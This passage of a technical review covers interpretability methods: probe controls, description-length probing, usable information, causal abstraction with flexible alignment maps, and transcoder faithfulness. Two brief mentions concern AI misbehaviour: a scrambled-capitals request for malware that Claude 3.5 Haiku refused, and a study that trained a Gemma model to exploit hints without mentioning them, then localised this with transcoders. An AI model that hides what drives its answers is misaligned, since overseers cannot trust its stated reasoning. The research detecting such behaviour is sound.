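This is a good reason not to treat selectivity as a score to maximise, but a less convincing reason to ignore the control. If a probe has memorised that "dog" is a noun, that fact is stored in the probe's weights, and the researcher wanted to know what was in the subject network's weights. The two sides also disagreed less than they seemed to. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed their own control, which compares an activation with a version stripped of context. Belinkov's review of the debate, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), reports that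 Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two kinds of control almost equivalent.

### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned ease of extraction into a number of bits. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their tags, while Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags as cheaply as possible. She can send him a probe and then correct its mistakes, which costs

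$$L = L_{\text{param}}(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The first term is the description length of the probe's weights $\theta$. The second is the description length of the tags $y_i$ given the activations $x_i$, and it is small when the probe gives the right tags high probability.

The two-bit example shows what this adds. Take 1,000 cases, with the four combinations equally common, and charge 16 bits per weight.

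| Subject and probe | Weights | Cost of probe | Cost of labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores two bits; linear probe | 3 | 48 | 1,000 | 1,048 |
| Stores two bits; two hidden units | 9 | 144 | about 0 | 144 |
| Also stores whether they differ; linear probe | 4 | 64 | about 0 | 64 |

Accuracy is 100% in both of the last two rows, but the description is less than half as long when the subject has already done the comparison. In the first row, the probe does best by giving every case a probability of 50%, even though a linear boundary can get three of the four cases right. A standard linear probe becomes more confident as its weighted sum grows, so with such a boundary it would be confidently wrong on the fourth case, which adds more to the loss than the other three cases take away.

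Voita and Titov also use a version that never sends the weights. Alice sends a small first batch of tags, both train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} C_j, \qquad C_j = -\log_2 q_{j-1}(Y_j\mid X_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible tags, $S$ is the number of batches, and $n_1$ is the number of tags in the first batch. $C_j$ is the length of the code for batch $j$'s tags $Y_j$, given its activations $X_j$, using the probe $q_{j-1}$ trained on all the earlier batches. A property that the probe can learn from a few examples gets a short code.

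They tested the first method on Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random tags | Code length in kilobits: real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo encodes the random tags better than English grammar. The code lengths are shorter for the real tags, which correctly indicates that ELMo encodes those better. The method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

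*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness in this approach. Alice and Bob have to agree beforehand on which weights get short descriptions, and a different agreement gives different results. I chose 16 bits per weight in the example above somewhat arbitrarily for illustration, and a code with a single short symbol for "compare two bits" would almost erase the difference between the two subjects.

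Their alternative is to report accuracy and complexity together. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes form a curve that shows how much accuracy each increase in complexity buys. For linear probes, they trace the curve by minimising

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid h_i) + \lambda\|W\|_*$$

for many values of $\lambda$. The last factor, the nuclear norm, is a measure of the size of the weight table $W$, so a larger $\lambda$ forces a simpler probe. For multi-layer probes, they measure complexity by how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels.

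The curves show that simplicity is no better than accuracy as a sole criterion. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation of a word, ahead of BERT's, is a long list of zeros with a single 1 marking which word it is. Pimentel and colleagues call this result nonsensical. It happens because part-of-speech tagging is too easy, since a dictionary lookup gets 86% of English tags right. When they switched to working out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT was well ahead in English, with an area under the curve of 0.57 against 0.40 for fastText. They still consider how to measure a probe's complexity an open problem.

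Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the observer into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that the observer is able to use. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

is the lowest average error that any of them can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and the usable information is the improvement over predicting without $X$:

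$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

In the two-bit example, the usable information is 0 bits for a standard linear probe and 1 bit for a probe with two hidden units. It is 0.19 bits for an observer who draws the best straight line and assigns 75% confidence to every answer. If the observer has no limits, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information, and the argument about unlimited probes applies again.

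Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. It contains as much information about the plans as the original text, but only someone who can decrypt it can use that information. Decryption therefore creates usable information, whereas under the data-processing inequality no processing can create mutual information. A network's layers can do something similar when they turn raw text into a form that later layers can easily use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons between networks.

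I think this is the most helpful of the definitions, because it replaces "is it in the activation?" with "who could use it?"

 

It doesn't settle which predictors a researcher should allow. That choice is part of the wider question of how expressive an explainer should be. A linear probe isn't obviously the right choice, because the subject network's later layers contain MLPs and could compare two bits themselves.

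### The control depends on the subject too

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried to avoid using a separate probe. They left GPT-2's weights unchanged and trained only a prefix, a set of artificial tokens placed before the text, to make GPT-2 itself output the part of speech. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

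| Method | Trained GPT-2: real / random tags | Untrained GPT-2: real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% / 74.48% | 13.14% / 7.66% |
| Multi-layer probe | 94.01% / 69.58% | 47.89% / 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% / 48.75% | 38.84% / 35.76% |

The two networks give contradictory results for the prefix. On the trained network, it has the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.80 points, so it seems the most likely to learn the task itself. On the untrained network, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which gets 12.58%, so it seems the least likely to do so.

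The conflict comes from an assumption in the control task. To produce the random tag for "dog", a probe has to identify the word and then map it to the tag. The probe always has to learn the mapping itself, but how well it can identify the word depends on how clearly the activation encodes it. All three methods did much worse on random tags when the network was untrained. Hewitt and Liang's figures already included a milder case, in which the same linear probe got 71.2% of random tags right from ELMo's first layer and about 65% from its second.

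So a high control score shows that a probe can memorise from these particular activations, and the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. The result from the untrained network is also only partial evidence that the prefix reads information out rather than computing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix has trained weights and can learn something by itself, and that the noise in a random network may have prevented it from learning.

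### Probes and controls in 2026

Recent work mostly starts with linear probes and designs the control to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) chose linear probes, reasoning that they are simple enough to read what an activation encodes without learning the task.

They took activations from a language model while it reasoned step by step, inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was now correct. They used the probe to predict this outcome from the activation. Across 25 reasoning tasks, it scored an average of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

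Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting an activation's position. To control for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other link between activations and labels. Control probes trained on the shuffled labels scored only 0.55 and 0.53. The real probe beat its control on every task for both models, although in one case by just 0.04.

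In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a multi-layer probe only to follow up on simpler methods. The study tested six language models on 12 small tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. Nadaf started with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output weights to an earlier activation and so needs no training. Nadaf then used the multi-layer probe to look for answers that the logit lens had missed, and accepted the probe's result only if it beat a control with shuffled answers by at least 5 percentage points.

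The control exposed a false positive on all six models. When the task was to name an object's colour, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but the control scored 88% to 99%. There are few common colours, so a probe can do well by listing them without using the activation. On the first-letter task in one version of Google's Gemma 2, by contrast, the probe scored 91% and the control 35%.

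### Information the subject never uses

A probe can pass every control and still find something that plays no part in the subject's behaviour. Suppose the subject with two bits always outputs $a$. A linear probe reads $b$ perfectly, but flipping $b$ doesn't change the output. This problem is unavoidable in real networks because of the result that different inputs give different activations. If the activations preserve the whole input, they also preserve every detail that doesn't affect the output.

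Belinkov's review describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that shows this. They built training sets in which a grammatical property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help a model with its task. Probes could still predict the property from the trained models' activations.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change how the model encodes it and observe the effect. Early results were mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations so that they encoded more clearly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and the model got better at choosing matching verbs. Elazar and colleagues removed properties by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions the probes found. Removing an easily decoded property sometimes made little difference to the model's predictions. Belinkov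 therefore recommends intervention for testing what a model uses, and measures of probe complexity for testing how easily information can be extracted.

Elazar and colleagues' method deletes what linear probes can find, so it leaves anything that only a multi-layer probe could read. For example, if an activation stores two bits, no single direction represents whether they differ. Linear probes for that difference would find nothing to delete, and the network being studied could still compare the bits.

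A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to how to change an activation. Suppose the first number in an activation is a signal plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. But moving the activation along the probe's weights would change both numbers, even though only the first carries the signal. Mehrafarin and Konstas checked their own probes for this problem by comparing each probe's weights with its *activation pattern*, which estimates how the activations vary with the property. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the typical similarity was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern matched the difference between the average successful and unsuccessful activations almost exactly, at 0.99, so they built their interventions from the averages.

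An intervention can also succeed where probes find nothing. Nadaf added a vector to each model's activations to make it perform a task. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, this worked even though the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer. The multi-layer probe found it in five of those cases, and no method found it in the other five. Three of these last five involved object colours, where the control scored so highly that even a good probe had little room to beat it. The added vector may also have supplied an instruction that the original activation lacked, in which case there was no hidden answer to find.

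Intervening on the network being studied gives better evidence that it uses the information than any probe score does. But when a flexible learned map is used to choose which parts of the activation to change, the same dispute arises over whether the network or the map did the computing.

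## Why a flexible enough map fits any algorithm to any network

Researchers often use a method called *causal abstraction* to show that a network follows a particular algorithm. They write down the algorithm, name each intermediate value, and choose a map from the network's activations to those values. Then they make matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two still give the same answers. Researchers usually have to train the map.

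### One swap by hand

The standard example is the *hierarchical equality task*. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The answer is therefore yes for circle-circle with star-star and for circle-star with square-heart, but no for circle-circle with square-heart. An obvious algorithm first computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second does, then answers yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the same.

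Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network by hand that follows this algorithm. In a slightly simplified version, each object is a 0 or a 1, and four hidden units hold

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

The first two units are both 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The other two units do the same for the second pair. The network then computes

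$$s = \big|(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)\big|$$

and answers yes if $s$ is 0. The natural map reads $B_1$ from the first two units and $B_2$ from the last two. To test it, we run the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, then run the base again with $h_1$ and $h_2$ copied from the source.

| Run | Input | Hidden units | $s$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 and 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | no |
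| Source | 0, 1 and 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with $h_1$, $h_2$ from source | 0, 0 and 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

Now we make the same swap in the algorithm. The base's second pair is mismatched, and we take the value "mismatched" for the first pair from the source. Both pairs now count as mismatched, so the algorithm also answers yes. This agreement is informative because the algorithm answers no to each input on its own.

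A wrong map can fail this test. Suppose we had assigned $h_1$ and $h_3$ to $B_1$. Let the base input be 0, 0 and 0, 0, and the source input be 0, 1 and 0, 0. After the swap, the algorithm has one mismatched pair and outputs no. But $h_1$ and $h_3$ are 0 in both runs, so copying them changes nothing and the network still outputs yes.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two agree:

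$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%.

### Training the map

A trained network rarely keeps $B_1$ in two units of its own. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but they could after rotating the space of activations. They used a method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains an *alignment map* $\phi$. This is an invertible function that turns an activation into a new list of the same length. Researchers swap some entries of the new list and then convert it back:

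$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{entries } 1 \text{ to } k \text{ of } \phi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{the remaining entries of } \phi(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $\phi$ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers therefore train the explainer, $\phi$, directly on the result they hope to find.

In DAS, each entry of the new list is a weighted sum of the old entries. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens when the map doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

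### The theorem and its proof

If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, Sutter and colleagues proved, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, with an IIA of 100%. The result covers swaps like the one above, where each copied value comes from running the network on some input. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can form a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
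- Different inputs give different activations at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof supports this for transformer language models.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network is large enough to assign a neuron to each step of the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
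- The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

For every activation that occurs in an ordinary run, the proof has $\phi$ fill each entry of the new list with a number that no other activation has in that entry, so any single entry identifies the whole input. There are enough numbers to do this because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not.

Suppose that after a swap the first entry is 0.52, from the source, and the second is 0.17, from the base. Anyone with a table of barcodes could look up both inputs, work through the algorithm on paper, and find that the answer should be yes. So the proof defines $\phi^{-1}$ to map the pair (0.52, 0.17) to an activation that makes the network answer yes. Such an activation exists by the third assumption. Tiny changes to it don't affect the answer, so infinitely many other activations give the same answer, and each combination of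 barcodes can have its own, which keeps $\phi$ invertible.

In this construction the map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only turns an activation into an answer. Without a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$ and the network runs as usual. The map therefore can't correct a mistake in an ordinary run, which is why the theorem needs the fifth assumption.

Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, because the map depends on perfect information about the activations and how the network responds to them. The map is essentially a lookup table. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but gives no reason to expect that training on a limited set of examples would find it, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others.

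### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

To see what training does find, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activation alone, so researchers can only choose which neurons to swap. The linear map is the kind that DAS uses. The third is a reversible network, which splits the activation into halves $a$ and $b$ and computes

$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

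$F$ and $G$ can be arbitrarily complicated, because subtracting $G(a')$ and then $F(b)$ always recovers the original halves. Stacking more of these layers makes the map more flexible.

The first experiments used a small network with three layers of 16 units, trained on hierarchical equality until it was almost always right. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm above was much worse at the third layer, which seems to show where the network keeps $B_1$ and $B_2$. With a ten-layer reversible map, the match was close to perfect at every layer.

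The most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. An untrained network breaks the fifth assumption, but the experiments measure answers after swaps, and the map can supply the answer itself through a swap.

Another experiment is more telling, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. It relies on two formulas that always give the same answer:

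$$(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R) \;=\; Q \wedge (P \vee R)$$

Each letter stands for whether one pair of objects matches, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the left-hand formula in its second layer, and another to hold those of the right-hand formula. With linear maps, each network matched its own formula perfectly at that layer, but the left-hand network matched the other formula only about 75% of the time, and the right-hand network about 65%. With reversible maps, both networks matched both formulas almost perfectly.

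So a perfect match doesn't identify the algorithm. Maxime Méloux and others had already shown that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different parts of it. Flexible maps make this problem worse by removing differences that simpler maps can detect.

The language-model experiments used *indirect object identification*. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four Pythia language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest ever learn the task.

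With random weights, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm almost perfectly under a reversible map. The fully trained 31M and 70M models could also be matched, though less accurately. These matches can't be evidence that the networks learned the algorithm, because the random ones were never trained and the two trained ones can't do the task.

But training didn't always find a map that fit. One candidate algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object and leaves everything else to the last step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. A reversible map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55% even on those swaps. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

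### What a simpler map can still show

As a network learns its task, simpler maps begin to work. The 410M Pythia model starts to learn indirect object identification at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map gave nearly perfect matches before and throughout training, so its score is almost useless for judging what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's and came close to perfect only at the end.

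Because of the theorem, a very flexible map's success is little evidence about the network, but the simplest map that succeeds still depends on what the network has learned. As with probes, though, researchers have no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them to think the model stores this information linearly, but that they can't formally justify this view.

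The flexible maps also worked on unseen inputs, which is more surprising because a lookup table wouldn't. Sutter and colleagues leave the reason open, though one of their experiments suggests part of it. Their main language-model tests used new sentences, but the names could also appear in the training data. When they tested with completely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410M model. On the trained model, the reversible map was still perfect and the linear map did fairly well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned to recognise particular names in the activations, which would be enough for new sentences about the same people.

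Memorising names can't explain the results on hierarchical equality, where the objects are random lists of numbers. The map probably learned to compare the objects itself. Even an untrained network's activations preserve the input, so a flexible map has all the information it needs, just as a probe with two hidden units can compare two stored bits. If so, the map generalises because it has learned the task, and good performance on new inputs isn't enough to show that the network has learned it too.

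### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers made a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves through a fixed set of states. A rock's physical state changes slightly from moment to moment. To make it implement a machine that goes through states A, B and A, we can label its state at noon "A", its state a second later "B", and its state a second after that "A". John Searle made a similar argument in 1992 about a wall that runs a word processor.

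David Chalmers replied that labels like these describe only what did happen. A computer running the program would have entered a different state if its input had been different, but nothing about the rock ensures that it would have done the same. He also required each part of the machine's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts to affect one another as the parts of the state do.

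Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger triviality argument than the ones Chalmers was answering. A swap tests what would happen if an intermediate value were different, and the algorithms in the theorem have separate parts, yet every algorithm still matches. Chalmers's requirements therefore can't rule out the unwanted matches as long as we can divide the network into parts however we like.

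Labelling a rock, however, gives us no control over it, while a swap through $\phi$ changes the network's answer as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

### Restricting the map

By Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps, such as the linear ones. They illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality that has two intermediate values. One records whether the first pair matches, and the other is the final answer, which the circuit computes in one step from all four objects. The circuit doesn't store whether the second pair matches, though we could work it out by comparing the two values. To imitate a change to the first pair alone, we would also have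 to rewire the part that computes the final answer. If the allowed maps permit such rewiring, the circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm, which many people would find hard to accept.

They propose choosing among maps by asking which ones help predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she compares each pair and then compares the results. We would expect her to solve it with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. If she can tell them apart but still fails, we should doubt the explanation. The untrained Pythia model fails a test of this kind when the names change.

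This standard is sensible and has some support. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would cope with variations on a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. But they also suggest that even multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn the maps in the theorem. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but reversible networks easily matched the others.

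Sutter and colleagues more cautiously advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to think that a network stores the relevant values linearly. Other researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity. In both cases, the conclusion about the network depends on an assumption about how it encodes information, and the swaps alone can't establish that assumption. Linear storage is the wrong assumption for some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. They store an item's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, so a linear map can't separate the items. However, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable stored non-linearly.

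### Misleading results from linear maps

A linear map can mislead too, even when it picks out a single direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes in a number $x$, holds the three values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is $2 \cdot 0 + x = x$.

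If the input is 2, the hidden values are (2, 0, 2), and if it is 6, they are (6, 0, 6). Copying the first two values from the second run into the first gives (6, 0, 2), and the output is still 2. This makes sense, since the first value has no effect on the output and the second is always 0. But suppose we copy only the direction halfway between them, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(2,0,2) + \frac{6-2}{2}(1,1,0) = (4,2,2), \qquad 2\times 2 + 2 = 6$$

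The output is now 6. According to Makelov and colleagues, the swap has activated a dormant pathway, which makes it look as if the direction $v$ carried the input. The first value differs between the runs but can't affect the output. The second can, but it is the same in every run, so swapping either value alone would leave the output unchanged. Swapping along $v$ changes the output because $v$ mixes the two.

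They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. Copying along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. After replacing the layer's weights with random ones, they also found a direction with an even stronger effect.

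In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network partly supports the first point. The direction $v$ carries a signal that depends on $x$, and the output weights turn that signal into exactly $x$, while the contributions from the other two perpendicular directions cancel out. We could therefore call $v$ the real channel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, but argue that in a real transformer the same redescription would have to mix values from an MLP layer with values from the residual stream, which are separate components. They also tested their directions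 on sentences with different names, objects and templates from those used in training, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

More recent work attributes much of the problem to the training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned direction with copying the whole activation, which involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, copying along $v$ raises the output by 4, copying along the perpendicular direction in the same two values lowers it by 4, and copying the third value raises it by 4. The total is 4, which is the effect of copying the whole activation.

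The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours parts that overshoot. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction on film reviews in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying along it moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. They then changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input. In tests on fourteen models, this removed most of the excess at the last activation before the output.

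The finding supports both Wu and colleagues' suspicion of the training method and the warning that a successful swap can be misleading. Even in Makelov and colleagues' example of a sound result, copying along a single direction in GPT-2's residual stream reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from copying the whole activation. The direction passed their other checks and may well carry the information they were looking for, but the extra 17 points are not evidence that it does.

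## Transcoders that reach the right output by another route

A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output using only a few features at a time. Unlike an alignment map, it isn't fitted to an algorithm that a researcher has already written down, so its training doesn't favour anyone's hypothesis. It can still mislead, because it may produce the right output through steps that the original network never takes.

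### Replacement models and error terms

Ordinary MLPs are hard to trace because, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, an interpretable feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one feature's effect on the next means accounting for all of those neurons at once. If a transcoder replaces the MLP, the effect passes through a handful of features instead.

Replacing every MLP with transcoders gives a *replacement model*, a rough copy of the subject that keeps its attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model. Its top next-token prediction matched the subject's on about half of their test prompts, which excluded prompts that the subject got wrong or that were very easy for it.

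To study a single prompt, they correct the copy. At each layer and position they record what the transcoder missed,

$$\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the prediction, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns. On that prompt, the corrected copy now matches the subject exactly, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and the error terms. A diagram of these contributions is an *attribution graph*.

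An error term represents whatever the transcoder failed to capture. It contributes to later features, but the graph doesn't show where it came from, so tracing stops there. Suppose a feature receives 3 units of input from a "Texas" feature, 1 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error term. Known sources supply 80% of its input. The *completeness score* averages this share over the graph, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer. The *replacement score* is stricter because it counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the answer. In a chain of three nodes that are each 80% complete, this score would be $0.8^3$, or about 51%.

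Sometimes the errors hide the computation researchers want to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

Large reconstruction errors can also be useful. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. They then applied cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model to this model, and located the new computation by finding where reconstruction failed, mostly in layers 20 to 23. But the transcoders couldn't separate the use of hints from harmless changes in format. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change.

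### From describing states to describing steps

A transcoder can have a small error and still misdescribe how the subject computes. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks that he and others underestimated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder's description of an activation is valid if its features have clear meanings and add up to that activation, even if the subject computes in some other way. A transcoder's features describe how one state leads to the next, and that description can be false even when the features have clear meanings and reproduce the output on all the training text.

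Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for whether a replacement works by the subject's own mechanisms. An unfaithful replacement may behave differently from the subject on unusual text, where researchers often want to predict the subject's behavior.

A transcoder's method can differ only so much from the subject network's, because the transcoder has to match the values the network actually produces after every layer. Mergesort and quicksort return the same list, but if they also had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably be the same method. Olah gives an example, small enough to check by hand, in which this requirement doesn't prevent the transcoder from using a different method.

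### A feature that memorises one input

The subject in the example takes in a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an input of 0.4, the first neuron outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0. For −0.4, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. The transcoders Olah trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly.

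He then made one input appear repeatedly, the list $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. Even when $p$ made up only 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Here $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three numbers. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. At $p$ the sum is 3, so the feature's strength is 1 and it adds $(1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$, which is the right answer. If any of the three numbers is 0, the sum is at most 2 and the feature is off. The feature recognises $p$ and writes out the stored answer, but the subject has no such unit and treats $p$ like any other input.

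If the first number is reduced from 1 to 0.9, the subject returns 0.9, 1, 1. The memorising feature falls to 0.9 and, if no other feature is active, the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The transcoder has changed all three numbers together, while the subject handles each one separately.

When the subject hasn't memorised an input, the transcoder forms such a feature only if the input recurs in the transcoder's training data and the training penalises active features. The penalty favours memorising because one active feature can then replace three. When Olah varied how often the input recurred and how strong the penalty was, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

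Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. Language models probably memorise some of these, and a transcoder feature for a memorised passage would be correct. But a researcher can't tell from the transcoder's reconstruction error whether the model has memorised a given passage.

### Matching the response to small changes

The memorising feature gives itself away when an input changes slightly, which suggests a remedy. The *Jacobian* of a layer is a table of how much each output changes per small change in each input. For the first three numbers, at $p$, the two tables are

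$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

*Jacobian matching* adds the sum of the squared differences between them to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2$$

In this example the sum is 6. Computing full tables for a real layer would be extremely expensive, so Olah estimates the sum by changing the input in a random direction $v$ and comparing the two responses:

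$$K\,\mathbb{E}_v\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\|^2$$

The constant $K$ is 1 if each entry of $v$ is randomly +1 or −1. A quarter of such directions move all three numbers the same way, giving responses of $(1,1,1)$ and $(3,3,3)$, up to sign. The squared distance between these responses is 12. For the other directions it is 4, so the average is again 6.

Adding this penalty removed the memorising feature in Olah's experiment, although the features for the three numbers in $p$ were still slightly off.

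A transcoder could exploit the sparsity penalty by learning a feature that is steep but barely active. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has a strength of only 0.01 at $x = 1$, but its slope there is 100. If the penalty depends on the total strength of the features, this one adds almost nothing to the penalty but can still change the Jacobian a great deal. A penalty closer to a count of active features helps, and Olah suggests also penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

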